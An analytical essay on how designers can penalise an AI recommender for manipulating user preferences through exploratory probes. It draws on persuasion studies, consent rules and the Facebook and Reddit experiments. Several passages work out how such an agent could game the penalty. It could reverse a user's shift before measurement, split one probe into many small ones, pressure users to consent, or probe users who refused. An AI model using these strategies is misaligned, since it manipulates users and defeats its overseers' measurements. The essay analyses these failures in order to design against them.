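As under full charging, an agent charged according to a forecast gains from optimism and has no reason to check on users afterwards. Even unbiased errors cause trouble if the agent can choose among several probes. Suppose the correct charge for each probe is 16, so none is worth running, but each forecast is equally likely to be 12 or 20. A probe seems worth running if its forecast is 12. An assistant with one probe available therefore runs it half of the time. With two, it runs a probe three-quarters of the time, and with ten it almost always does. Each time, it has underestimated how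 persistent the probe's effects are.

Charging the agent after measurement eventually corrects such errors. An assistant that expected every shift to fade would be charged 24 for each impressionable user, and further training could improve its forecasts. But those users would already have changed. The agent would also escape the charge for anyone who left before the measurement, and for any probe it ran shortly before the company replaced it. Follow-up studies do lose participants. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) contacted participants again after several months in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2,782 of about 4,055 answered the questions about their attitudes.

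A deposit would deal with part of this. The designer charges the agent for the whole shift immediately, then refunds the part that has worn off by the end of the window. In the reading example, the deposit averages 16 and the refund averages 4, so an assistant that counts on the refund still faces a total of 13 and probes. If the user leaves, there is no refund. An agent that plans only a week ahead would ignore the refund and behave as it does under full charging. Missing data and short planning therefore make the agent more cautious under a deposit, whereas they make it less cautious under a charge that arrives later.

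### How long AI's influence has lasted in experiments

Predicting that an effect will fade requires evidence, and several randomised studies have measured how long the effects of conversations with AI last. In the best known, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. Some then discussed it for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it, while others discussed something unrelated. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had UK adults discuss political issues with models instructed to persuade them. The 2026 study led by Hackenburg and Wagner compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters, on ten UK policy questions. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated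 Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether a reflective conversation could make people more intellectually humble.

| Study | What changed | People | Delay | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 748 in the experiment, as corrected | 2 months | About all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Agreement with political statements | 29,560 in the experiment | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
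| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Agreement with policy positions | 2,782 at follow-up | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Teng and colleagues, 2026 | Moral judgements | 47 at follow-up | 14 to 16 days | About all |
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, 2026 | Intellectual humility | 400 | 14 days | About all |

Costello and colleagues originally reported that the conversation reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation did, on a 100-point scale. They found no significant change between the end of the conversation and either the ten-day or the two-month follow-up. An effect remained even when they assumed that the 14% of people who missed the follow-up had returned to their old beliefs.

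*Science* later published a notice about errors in the data and in how the study had screened participants. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers reported that their corrected results matched the originals in direction, significance and substantive size. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with an abstract that still reports an effect after two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan as saying that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

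Effects on political attitudes faded much more. In the 2026 study, AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

Together, the two political studies suggest that the effects fade more slowly over time. If about 40% of an effect remained after one month and it kept shrinking at that rate, almost nothing would remain after ten. The later study found 14% remaining, measured mostly at around ten months. The studies used different models and issues, so this comparison is rough, but it gives designers a reason not to assume that the rest of a shift will soon disappear because most of it did in the first month.

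Teng and colleagues come closest to measuring values. Their chatbot argued for leniency when someone had rated an act above the midpoint of a nine-point immorality scale, and for strictness when they had rated it below. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately afterwards and to 6.81 two weeks later. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as strengthening, but ratings of the control scenarios also fell. Subtracting that fall leaves an effect of 0.47 points at both times.

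The study was small, and most participants were young people recruited through a university. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, so some of the movement could also have occurred because extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people answer again. The researchers report that they ruled this out with further analyses.

These findings would lead the reading assistant to different decisions. If all of the average shift of 2 units lasted, the total loss from probing would be 17, and the assistant would not run the probe. If 40% lasted, the total would be 7.4, and if 14% lasted, it would be 3.2. The assistant probes unless it expects at least 87.5% of the average shift to last, so its decision depends largely on which experiment its forecast resembles.

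An average also leaves out how persistence varies between people. If 14% of an effect remains, everyone may have kept about 14% of their shift, or about 14% of people may have kept all of it. A designer who wants to protect individuals needs to know which of these happened. Effects can also spread beyond the topic discussed. Costello and colleagues found that arguing against one conspiracy theory also reduced belief in others by about 3 points on average, so checking only the subject of a probe could miss part of the change.

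None of these studies shows how long a change in someone's tastes would last. Someone who has learned a fact that undermines a conspiracy theory has no obvious reason to return to the theory, and might welcome the change. A taste for one-sided articles doesn't rest on evidence in the same way, so it might fade faster. But people choose more of what they like, so a new taste could sustain itself.

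The studies also asked people for ratings instead of observing what they chose. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Tracking survey answers over time therefore doesn't show whether people's choices changed or later returned to normal.

Most of these conversations were also deliberate attempts to persuade, but a probe doesn't have to be. When Rahman and colleagues used a chatbot that made no recommendations, the shift in people's value priorities had almost disappeared by the next task. Mild probes may have smaller lasting effects, but one experiment on value priorities is not enough to justify a general exemption.

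### Restoring a user's preferences

An agent penalised only for influence that remains has a reason to offset its influence, since it can undo the effect before anyone measures it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* gives an example where offsetting is desirable. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, because otherwise the wind may knock over a vase. In another example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then puts it back to reduce its penalty, and the vase breaks. The paper distinguishes the two cases on the grounds that opening the door was a means of doing the task, while keeping the vase on the belt safe was the purpose of the task.

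This distinction seems to favour reversing a shift caused by a probe, because the shift is a means of learning, like the open door. But the user may have come to value the new taste and made friends or plans because of it. They may then want the reversal even less than they wanted the original shift.

The reading assistant would have a strong incentive to reverse the probe's effect before the designer measures it. The probe reveals which users are impressionable, and the assistant will lose 24 points for each of them at measurement. Suppose a week of content with the opposite slant would push them back. That content earns 4 points and the familiar feed earns 5, so the assistant would give up 1 point to avoid losing 24. The user would have moved 3 units one way and 3 units back, and the measured shift would be zero. If the assistant plans for this from the start, the expected loss from the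 original probe falls from 13 points to 1.5.

A stepwise baseline creates the opposite problem. It counts the second push as a new shift of 3 units from where the user would otherwise stay, so the assistant receives another penalty of 24 and the first penalty remains. The assistant would then never restore anyone's preferences, even if the user would welcome it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* concludes that existing baselines either allow harmful offsetting or prevent both harmful and useful offsetting.

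An agent may also be unable to restore a preference accurately. The chatbot in Teng and colleagues' experiment made people stricter about some scenarios and more lenient about others, so AI can push judgements in either direction. But the experiment did not push anyone's judgement one way and then back, and a person who has heard arguments for both sides may not end up where they started. A designer could let the agent reverse a shift only when the user knows about it and asks for the reversal. Otherwise, the agent could stop the probe, let the shift fade if it will, and receive a penalty for whatever remains.

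### What temporary shifts can leave behind

Someone whose preferences change for only a week may do something that week which they can't undo, such as spending their savings or ending a friendship. In Hackenburg and Wagner's 2026 study, people who had talked with an AI fundraiser gave Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group who had talked about something unrelated. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the AI group did not give detectably more than the control group. A penalty based on the lasting change in willingness to give could therefore be close to zero, even though the donors did not get their money back. In this case the sum was small and the cause was good, which may not be true of other choices.

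The designer can add a separate penalty for permanent consequences. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a reader makes an irreversible choice because of the probe, and the designer values the harm at 40 points. This adds 2 points to the expected penalty, raising it from 13 to 15, which equals what the assistant gains. Relative reachability is better suited to this task than to measuring tastes, since spending savings puts some future situations out of reach. The designer could also forbid probes when a user is about to make an important decision, provided the assistant can recognise one.

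Temporary shifts can also add up. Suppose an assistant probes a user once a week, each probe moves the user by 1 unit in the same direction, and half of the accumulated shift fades every week. The user soon stays about 1 to 2 units from their original preferences for as long as the probes continue. But if the designer assesses each probe separately after eight weeks, only 1/256 of a unit remains from each, and the penalty per probe at λ = 8 is about 0.03 points. An agent could exploit this by replacing one large probe with many small ones.

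To prevent this, the designer could measure the user's total distance from a baseline without any of the probes, at regular intervals while the probing continues. Leaving four weeks between probes would also help, because only a sixteenth of each shift would remain when the next began, and the user would never be more than about 1.07 units from the baseline. These figures depend on a constant rate of fading, which the political studies give reason to doubt. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound their effects. Spacing makes no difference for a user whose shifts don't fade at all, and ten probes in the same direction would leave that person 10 units away.

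## Exempting probes the user has agreed to

A designer usually can't know in advance whether a probe's effects will fade for a particular user, but can ask that user for permission. Someone who agrees to a week of unusual articles, knowing that it may change their tastes, has less reason to complain than someone who finds out later. If the manipulation penalty exists to protect people from changes they haven't accepted, perhaps it shouldn't apply to changes they have.

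### Three forms of agreement

The user can agree to each probe before it starts, give a standing opt-in that allows probes of a stated kind within fixed limits, or be told about a probe afterwards and have the right to object. Each of these can excuse a preference shift only if the user learns what may change, by how much, for how long, and how to stop it. The terms for the reading assistant might look like this.

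| | Consent to each probe | Standing opt-in | Disclosure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may change | Taste for one-sided articles | Tastes in news, but nothing about friends or family | The change the assistant measured |
| By how much | A little for some readers, a lot for others | Never more than 2 units from the baseline | This reader's own shift, not the average |
| For how long | One week of content, with effects that may last | Four probes a year, then the permission expires | How much of the shift remains now |
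| How to stop | A button that restores the familiar feed | The same button, plus withdrawal from all later probes | An objection that ends probing and erases what the assistant learned |

A standing opt-in depends heavily on its limits, because the user doesn't know when each probe will happen. Disclosure afterwards is the weakest form of agreement, because nobody can refuse a shift that has already happened. An objection must therefore have consequences for the assistant. Suppose it restores the full charge, which averages 16 at λ = 8, and makes the assistant forget the user's type. If ten weeks remain, the assistant gains 14 from a user who doesn't object and loses 17 from one who does. It would still probe without asking if it expected fewer than about 45% of users to object.

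The designer also needs a test of whether someone has really agreed. The *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (DETOUR Act), a 2023 US Senate bill, offers one. It defines consent as a free and affirmative act that clearly authorises a specific practice, after the user has seen a clear and conspicuous description of it. Agreement by anyone under 17 doesn't count, and neither does a clause in a general contract or service agreement. The terms that people accept when they open an account would therefore not exempt a probe.

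### What the exemption does to exploration

In the reading example, a valid exemption removes the influence penalty and leaves only the lost service of 1. The assistant therefore probes even if only one ordinary week follows, because the expected total over the probe week and the next is 10.5 with the probe and 10 without it.

If 40% of readers agree to be probed and the assistant probes only them, a company that wants an average of two probes per reader would run five on each person who agreed. This is one reason a standing opt-in should limit the number of probes as well as their size.

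Refusing a probe may not protect a user from it, because the exemption only removes the penalty for probing users who agree. Users who refuse are still subject to full charging, under which the assistant probes whenever at least twelve weeks follow the probe. It would therefore probe people who had explicitly refused, because the information is worth more than the penalty. To make a refusal effective, the designer has to forbid the probe for anyone who refuses.

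The people who agree may also differ from those who don't. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, suggest that people who dislike experiments are less likely to volunteer and more likely to drop out, which leaves a less representative sample. Suppose 60% of resilient readers agree to the probe but only 20% of impressionable ones do. Three-quarters of those who agree are then resilient. The probe shifts everyone who agrees by an average of 1.5 units, but it would shift those who refuse by an average of 2.33.

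A designer who applied the first figure to everybody would badly misjudge the readers who refused. For each of them, the designer would forecast a total loss from probing of 13, less than the information's apparent value of 15. The true loss would be 19.7, and the information would be worth only 10 because this group has fewer resilient readers to benefit from it.

In this case, the assistant learns about the reader even from their answer to the request. A reader who agrees has a 75% chance of being resilient, so the varied feed is worth 6 on average after the penalty, compared with 5 for the familiar feed. The assistant would therefore give this reader the varied feed even if it never ran the probe. But the reader only agreed to one week of unusual articles, and may not expect the assistant to treat that agreement as evidence of their character. A designer who wants to prevent this has to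 stop the assistant from using the answer for anything except deciding whether to run the probe.

### Persuading users to agree

With ten weeks to follow, each additional user who agrees is worth 14 points to the assistant, which gives it a reason to make its requests persuasive. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) gives an idea of how much a conversation can change someone's answer. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. That conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question.

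Users' agreement to a probe might be harder or easier to obtain than their agreement with a policy. But if the assistant could raise the rate of agreement to probes by 21 percentage points, it would gain about 3 points for each user it asked. It would then have an incentive to provide somewhat worse service to have that conversation.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A request for consent can reasonably include reasons. But an agent that gains from agreement will also choose which reasons to mention, when to ask, and how often to ask again.

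The simplest safeguard is to have people write the request and give the agent no control over its wording or timing. Telling a language model to stay neutral may not be enough. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* reports that models rewriting social media posts on contested topics changed the direction of the posts even when researchers told them to preserve the meaning. If the agent must hold the conversation itself, the designer could adapt the path-specific objective from Farquhar and colleagues. The agent would then plan as if users agreed at the rate a neutral request achieves, whatever it told them.

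### Agreeing to a change that nobody can describe

An exemption for agreed probes assumes that people can accept a change before they know what it will be. This seems possible for the one-sided probe, because the assistant can describe the range of outcomes without knowing the reader's type. It can tell the reader that about half of people become slightly keener on one-sided articles for a few days, while the other half become much keener and stay that way. People accept similar gambles when they take a medicine with known side effects.

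But a probe is often most informative when no one has measured how people respond to a new kind of content, and then the AI can't honestly tell users how large the shift might be when it asks for their agreement. Users may also misjudge what the change would be like. Someone who finds one-sided articles tedious might agree to a week of them because they can't imagine wanting more.

In such cases the user can agree to a limit instead. Suppose a reader accepts a shift of up to 2 units, the assistant measures the shift every day, and the shift builds up evenly over the week. An impressionable reader will have moved 1.7 units after four days and would pass the limit on the fifth, so the assistant stops after the fourth. A resilient reader will have moved only 0.6 units by then. This difference may already identify the reader's type, in which case the last three days would have added influence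 but no information. However, the limit is only as reliable as the daily measurements, and frequent questions about someone's tastes may change those tastes.

The user's own view of the limit may also change. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. They leave open whether the assistant should follow her earlier instruction or her new one.

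A designer could treat requests to stop a probe differently from requests to extend or strengthen it. If the reader asks to stop, the assistant stops, whatever they said before. If the reader asks for a longer or stronger probe after it has begun, the assistant keeps to the original limit until the probe's effects have had time to fade, because the probe may have caused the request. This would sometimes temporarily frustrate a reader who has sincerely come to enjoy the new articles.

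### When the user knows about the probe

Asking for consent removes covertness, one of the usual marks of manipulation, but it may also ruin the measurement. Researchers at the University of Zurich did not tell Reddit users that an AI had written comments addressed to them. Disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, according to their statement in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

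People can change their views a good deal while knowing that a chatbot is trying to change them. In Kalla's experiment, one open conversation moved attitudes about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion, which moved them by only 0.034 standard deviations. This doesn't show that openness made the persuasion stronger, since the open conversation concentrated on the policy and the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise.

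A probe's results also have to predict how the user will behave later, when no one is testing them. A reader who knows about the probe might click on articles out of curiosity, or avoid them to prove a point. Suppose this reduces the probe's accuracy to 80%. If the AI is penalised for all the influence the probe causes, it takes 25 weeks for the probe's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks. With the exemption, it takes only two. Telling the user about a probe can therefore make it much less accurate but still worth running, although consent doesn't help once the results are too unreliable to change the choice of feed.

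A standing opt-in can reduce the problem by keeping the timing secret. The reader might know that the assistant will run probes in four of the next 52 weeks, but not which four. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article, citing the ethicist Sissela Bok, similarly suggests that people can accept or reject a general type of secret without learning the particular one, as when a society allows its government to keep war plans secret. The commenter suspected that Reddit users would have refused even this. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests explaining an experiment to participants at the end if telling them beforehand might distort the result. That works best in addition to an earlier opt-in, because on its own it has the weaknesses of approval after the fact.

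### Approval after the shift

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, volunteers followed instructions to give what they believed were electric shocks to another person. Most participants later said they were glad to have taken part, and Milgram cited their answers in defence of the research. *Shock Treatment*, a later paper on restaging the experiments, argues that Milgram won participants over only by convincing them that causing suffering was acceptable in the name of scientific progress. If so, the experiment itself helped produce the approval he used to defend it.

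The Dynamic Reward MDP makes the same problem precise. One of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, final reward, scores all the AI's actions by the person's final preferences. This is appealing because people often judge better in hindsight. But in the conspiracy content example, an AI with this objective would convert Bob even if it could act only once, because the converted Bob scores the conversion at +100. Carroll and colleagues call the objective a "carte blanche for influence incentives".

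An exemption based on later approval would have the same effect on the reading assistant. Suppose half of the resilient readers object when they hear about the probe, but only a tenth of the impressionable readers do, because most of them now like one-sided articles. At λ = 8, the assistant's expected penalty would be 4 for moving a resilient reader by 1 unit and only 2.4 for moving an impressionable reader by 3, even though the second shift is larger and lasts longer.

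Later answers still have some value as evidence. If someone objects to the probe even though it may have biased them in its favour, their objection is strong evidence against it. Approval is more credible from a resilient reader whose tastes have returned to normal than from an impressionable one whose tastes haven't. The designer can also describe the probe to similar people who haven't been through it and ask whether they would accept it. If most of them refuse while most participants approve, the probe probably caused the approval.

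### Asking every version of the user

The 2024 paper's more permissive test against inaction avoids relying on either the earlier or the later preferences alone. Carroll and colleagues call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward when the person in cognitive state θ scores every step, and a state is reachable if some policy could produce it. Inaction always passes, so to find something better where possible, their ParetoUD objective selects a policy that is Pareto efficient among those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good for every θ and better for some θ.

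One can read this as a formal stand-in for consent. Every version of the user, including versions that only the AI could bring about, can veto anything the AI does beyond inaction. The AI gains nothing by creating a version that approves, because the original must approve too.

Real consent is different because a person decides at a particular time and can accept a risk that some possible future self would regret. ParetoUD can't accommodate such a choice. It also requires the designer to know every reward function the user could come to have, since each of those possible versions of the user must approve the probe. When the probe's purpose is to find out how the user might change, the designer doesn't yet know what all those versions are.

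In the reading example, the criterion is first too permissive and then too strict. The worth of each feed doesn't depend on the reader's preferences, so every version of the reader scores the varied feed at 8 a week and the familiar feed at 5. ParetoUD therefore selects the varied feed for all eleven weeks, for a total of 88 rather than 55, even though impressionable readers shift by a unit every week. The scores cover what people read but not whether they mind being changed, so no version objects. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their model and suggest letting reward functions also score the move from one reward function to another.

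Suppose every version of the reader does mind the shift, and subtracts 8 points for each unit of it. An impressionable reader then scores the plan with the probe at 30 and the familiar feed at 55. A resilient reader would prefer the probe, by 76 to 55, but the assistant can't tell the two apart beforehand. If a plan has to pass for both types, only the familiar feed does, just as only inaction passes in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, the designer should consider whether to build the system at all.

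### Experiments on Facebook and Reddit

Companies and researchers have run large probes of this kind with much weaker forms of agreement. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the News Feeds of 689,003 people, leaving out some of their friends' positive posts in one part of the experiment and some of the negative ones in another. Each of these posts had between a 10% and 90% chance of being left out each time the feed was viewed. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in 2014 that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative ones. Removing negative posts had the opposite effect.

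The researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Such a general policy falls well short of the four requirements above, since users can't learn from it that their mood may change in a particular week or how to leave the experiment. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, the outcry focused on this lack of consent and of meaningful outside ethical review. But Yarkoni's *In defense of Facebook* (2014) called the anger misplaced.

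The average effect was small, so the penalty would have been small too. But consent would still matter, since people may object to a company altering their mood at all without asking.

The Zurich experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the AI's personas included a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor. A second model inferred each user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts so the comments could target that person. The researchers checked each comment for harm before posting it, and a university ethics committee had approved the study.

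Members found out only afterwards, and the moderators complained to the university. According to Retraction Watch, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but declined to block publication because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important. By contrast, the bioethicist Samia Hurst argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people who take part in a study do the researchers a service, so they are entitled to information about the risks even when these are low.

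The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. Asking them would have given the community some say without alerting each person to a particular comment, though moderators can't consent for every member.

The AI's instructions included the false claim that the Reddit users had given informed consent, iAfrica reports. A rule that exempts an agent whenever its instructions mention consent would have exempted every one of these comments. The exemption should instead depend on a record that comes from the users and that neither the agent nor the team running the probe can edit.

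### Do people object to the experiment or to what is in it?

Public anger over such cases may have more to do with the word "experiment" than with the influence. Meyer and colleagues tested this in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some read that the director had the precautions printed on every doctor's badge, others that he or she put up posters, and others that he or she ran a randomised experiment comparing the two. Participants rated the badges 3.93 for appropriateness on a five-point scale, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

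In the four studies where the researchers coded people's explanations, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% made that complaint about a policy imposed on everyone, although nobody had asked for consent in that case either.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, dispute this interpretation. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. If an experiment gives some people a dairy dessert and others a peanut dessert, 60% will find it objectionable, even though none of them objects to experimenting. An experiment should therefore be compared with the policy each person likes least. When the researchers estimated this for seven of the nine scenarios, experiments scored 3.48 and the least-liked policies 3.44. *Critical Condition*, by the same researchers,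 reports that people accepted corporate experiments whenever they accepted every policy in them, even if the experiments involved deception and no consent.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) then made this comparison directly in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, by having 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored lower than people's least-liked policy. However, while 44% ranked the experiment as the worst option, 37% ranked it as the best.

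Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis later reproduced the original finding, but not in six modified versions, and concluded that the aversion doesn't generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the modified versions changed too many things at once to show why the effect had disappeared. The evidence suggests that some people dislike experiments as such, but that the strength of this reaction depends a lot on the scenario and how researchers describe it.

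The practical danger for a manipulation penalty is a consent rule that applies only to probes. Over eleven weeks, showing everyone the varied feed shifts readers further on average than the plan that includes the probe. If the company needs permission to run the probe but not to change everyone's feed, the rule favours the plan with more influence and less learning. The exemption therefore makes sense only alongside a penalty on ordinary service. Mislavsky and colleagues' work also suggests that the designer could usefully ask whether readers would accept the probe's content if everyone received it permanently.

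### What the law requires

The Common Rule, the main US federal policy on human research, doesn't cover most company experiments because it applies to research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund. Inder Verma, the journal's editor, noted in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* about the Facebook paper that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the rule. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, decided that its own review programme didn't apply either, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Verma was still concerned that the data collection might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. Meyer and colleagues point out that even where the US rules apply, they don't always require consent for trials with minimal risk.

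Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which applies to companies, has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Because the effect alone is enough, an intention to learn would not by itself excuse a probe. But a week of one-sided articles would probably not cause significant harm, and the ban would be even less likely to cover a probe that was openly described. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute argue that the Act doesn't directly address subtle influence on opinions through AI drafting and editing.

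The DETOUR Act would have come closest to regulating probes. It would have required large online services to get each user's express consent before dividing users into groups for certain behavioural experiments. Services would have had to tell participants the general purpose of the research at least every 90 days, let them withdraw, and submit the experiments to an independent review board with the power to reject them. The bill also targeted interfaces that obtain consent by impairing a user's choice. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, senators introduced it in July 2023 and it died in January 2025 without leaving committee.

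The bill would have missed many probes even if Congress had passed it. It applied only to services with more than 100 million users in a 30-day period, which would have excluded a smaller company's reading assistant. It also covered only experiments designed to alter users' emotions, so a large company could have argued that its probe was designed to measure tastes, even if the probe also affected the reader's emotions.

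## Weighing influence against the information gained

An exemption removes the penalty from certain probes, such as those a user has agreed to. A designer can instead keep the penalty on every probe and set it against what the agent learns. This can mean either of two things. The agent may compare the penalty with the value of the information, which full charging already makes it do. Or the designer may also pay the agent an information credit for whatever the probe reveals, so that the agent probes when

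value of information + credit > lost service + λ × expected shift.

The value of information already includes everything the agent expects to gain by learning, so adding a credit counts the same benefit twice.

### A credit of 5 for one bit

Researchers usually measure information in bits. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. More generally, an agent's uncertainty is the entropy of its beliefs, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible answer. The information in a probe is the average amount by which it reduces that entropy. The reading assistant assigns equal probability to a reader being resilient or impressionable, and the one-sided probe reveals which, so the probe yields one bit.

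Suppose the designer awards the assistant 5 points per bit of information it gains. At λ = 8, the total loss from probing falls from 17 points to 12, and an assistant with ten weeks left now probes.

| Weeks after the probe | Worth of knowing the type | No credit (cost 17) | Credit of 5 (cost 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10.5 | Does not probe | Does not probe |
| 9 | 13.5 | Does not probe | Probes |
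| 10 | 15 | Does not probe | Probes |
| 11 | 16.5 | Does not probe | Probes |
| 12 | 18 | Probes | Probes |

The credit changes the decision only when nine, ten or eleven weeks follow, and in each case the probe does more harm than good by the designer's figures. If the credit is above 17, the assistant will probe even when no weeks follow and it cannot use the answer.

Bits are also a poor measure of what information is worth. A probe that is right 80% of the time yields only 0.28 bits but has almost half the value of a perfect probe. One that is right 62.5% of the time is worth nothing, but the agent would still get a small credit for it because it yields about 0.05 bits.

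Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, describe what such a credit can do to a recommender. A shop can show a customer any selection of its products, and the customer takes the one they like best. Their favourite is worth 1 point, their second choice 1/2, their third 1/3, and so on. The shop doesn't need to learn anything, because it can always show everything and let the customer choose. But a recommender that earns a credit for information about the customer's tastes will withhold the favourite once it knows it, to find out what comes second. With nine products, this reveals three bits of information and the customer loses half a point, so any credit above a sixth of a point per bit is enough to make the recommender do it.

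### Dividing the loss by the information

Russo and Van Roy propose a different way to use information. Because exact planning is usually too slow, their method, information-directed sampling, looks only one step ahead. It sets the probability of each action so as to minimise

(expected loss this step)² ÷ information gained about which action is best.

The expected loss is how much worse the agent does than if it already knew the best action. Because this loss is squared, an action with twice the loss has to yield four times the information to be equally attractive. The method counts only information about which action is best, so the shop's recommender would gain nothing by withholding the favourite.

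Russo and Van Roy don't consider actions that change the user, but one can include the manipulation penalty in the expected loss. An assistant that knew the reader's type would average 6.5 a week. The familiar feed scores 5, a loss of 1.5, and reveals nothing. The probe scores 4 − 16 = −12, a loss of 18.5, and reveals one bit. If the assistant probes with probability p and otherwise shows the familiar feed, the ratio is

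(1.5 + 17p)² ÷ p,

which is smallest when p = 1.5/17, or about 9%.

The chance of probing is thus the weekly value of knowing the type divided by the loss from finding it out, and it does not depend on how many weeks remain. If the assistant could run the probe in any of the eleven weeks, it would have about a 64% chance of doing so at some point, whereas under full charging it would never probe. It would be as likely to start in the last week, when the answer is useless, as in the first. Russo and Van Roy designed the method for long series of decisions, where one week more or less of future use hardly matters. A designer whose users may leave after a few months would have to add the remaining time to the formula.

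### When the agent plans too short-sightedly

A credit makes more sense if the agent undervalues information. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) explains many of the bonuses that researchers add to an agent's reward as corrections for this kind of error, since common learning algorithms ignore what information will be worth later. Suppose twenty weeks remain, and knowing the reader's type is therefore worth 30, but the assistant plans only nine weeks beyond the probe. It values the knowledge at 13.5 and wrongly refuses to probe. A credit of 5 raises this to 18.5, which is enough. But the same credit also makes the assistant probe when only nine weeks remain and the knowledge really is worth 13.5, which is too little to justify probing.

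Lidayan and colleagues work out which bonuses can never mislead an agent that plans perfectly. The designer first assigns a number, called a potential, to each state of the agent's knowledge. The bonus at each step must then be

γ × new potential − old potential,

where γ is the discount factor. They prove that bonuses of this form always leave the best plan unchanged, and that any other form will change it in some problem.

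A credit of this kind is later taken back. In the reading example, which has no discounting, the designer could add 5 points to the assistant's score when it learns the type and subtract them when it stops serving the reader. For an assistant that plans to the end, the two cancel. One that plans nine weeks ahead would leave out the subtraction when twenty weeks remain, and would correctly probe. With nine weeks remaining, it would include the subtraction and correctly decide against probing. With ten or eleven weeks left, the subtraction is just beyond its planning range, so it would probe even though the probe isn't quite worthwhile.

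In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025), Wan, Wu and colleagues rewarded a language model for learning about its user. The model taught simulated pupils who preferred different ways of learning. After each exchange, a second model guessed the pupil's preference from the conversation so far, and the teacher received a reward if the guess had improved. Another language model judged the teacher's lessons better personalised than those of an ordinarily trained model in about 75% of comparisons.

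The form of the credit mattered, as the theory predicts. When the researchers gave credit for the accuracy of the guess at every turn, instead of for its improvement, the teacher learned to prolong the conversation to collect more credit. A user would experience the same fault as an assistant that keeps asking questions after it has its answer. The judge preferred the lessons from one of the improvement-based credits in 81% of comparisons of overall quality.

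### Valuing a question by its future uses

Instead of paying a short-sighted agent a bonus, a designer can have it count the future uses of what it learns. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, do this for web agents that book travel, shop and arrange meetings for the same person over a long period. Their method, Active Preference Acquisition, asks which unknown preferences are worth a question. It values an unknown preference m at

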